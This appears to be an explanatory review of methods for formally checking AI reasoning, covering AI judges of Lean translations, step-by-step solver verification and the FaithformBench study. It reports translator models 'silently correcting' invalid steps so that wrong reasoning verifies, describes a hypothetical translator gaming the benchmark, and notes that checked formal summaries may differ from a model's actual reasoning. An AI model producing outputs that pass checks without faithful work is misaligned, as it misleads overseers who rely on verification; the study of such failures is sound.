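In *ProofPatch* (2026), an AI judge was right about 84.5 per cent of 1,487 statements, most of them at undergraduate level. It did much worse on harder mathematics. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, but only 40 of those flags were correct, so a judge like this would waste a lot of an expert's time.

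*ProofPatch* also collects evidence that Lean's kernel can check, such as a proof that a statement is false or that its assumptions contradict each other. This evidence is reliable but rarely adds to what the judge finds. It showed that 47 statements were false or had contradictory assumptions, and the judge had already flagged 40 of them. Letting the evidence overrule the judge changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better. Lean cannot refute most of the remaining mistranslations, which include true statements that differ in meaning from the source.

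### Checking an AI's reasoning step by step

Some systems translate an AI's written reasoning into logic so that a machine can look for mistakes. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into first-order logic (which has "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists") and uses a solver to check whether the step follows from the premises so far. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning, and adds a conclusion to the premises for later steps only after verifying it.

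When a solver verifies a step, it shows that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. It doesn't check that the translations are faithful or that the premises are true, and the original sentence may be wrong if either condition fails. Suppose a model writes, "Most of the patients recovered, and Anna was a patient, so Anna recovered." First-order logic has no quantifier for "most". If the translator writes "all patients recovered", the solver will correctly verify the step even though the original argument is invalid.

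*VeriCoT* can mark a step as untranslatable, which would be the right answer here, but only if the translator detects the problem. It can also take premises from common sense instead of the text, and so fill a gap in an argument by adding what is missing. Reviewers should therefore see the added premises as well as the "verified" label.

A failed step is also hard to interpret. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tests whether each step follows from the premises cited for it. A sound step can fail because its author forgot to cite a premise, so the paper retests failed steps with all the original premises. It also warns that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can follow from the premises even when some of the steps do not.

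The best test of these translators uses deliberately invalid reasoning. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it invalid. AI judges considered 97.8 per cent of the alterations effective. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. A faithful translator should turn a valid step into a true statement and an invalid step into a false one.

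Translators often turned invalid steps into true statements, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. In one example, the original step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and draws a conclusion that contains 45. The altered step replaces 45 with 51, which makes it wrong. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion follows from it. The prover therefore verified the wrong step.

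All four translators trained specifically for this work often silently corrected errors. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, also corrected the most errors on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training translators to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, corrected errors less often.

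A translator can score well on this test without being faithful. Cornish and colleagues describe one that outputs 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. It would get a perfect score although its output contains nothing of the original mathematics. The test can therefore rule out a translator, but when a translator passes, we still need to check what its statements mean.

The text the solver checks may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model first reasons in ordinary language and then writes a separate summary of formal steps. The solver checks only the summary. A valid summary supports the answer but does not show how the model reached it.

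Silent correction is easier when the translator is given the premises and the conclusion together, because it can adjust one to suit the other. A safer design translates the problem first, including the type of every variable, and keeps that translation fixed while it checks the steps. If Kimina had been unable to change x from a real number to a natural number, it could not have made the wrong step provable that way. Developers can also mix altered steps into normal use and count how many the system verifies.
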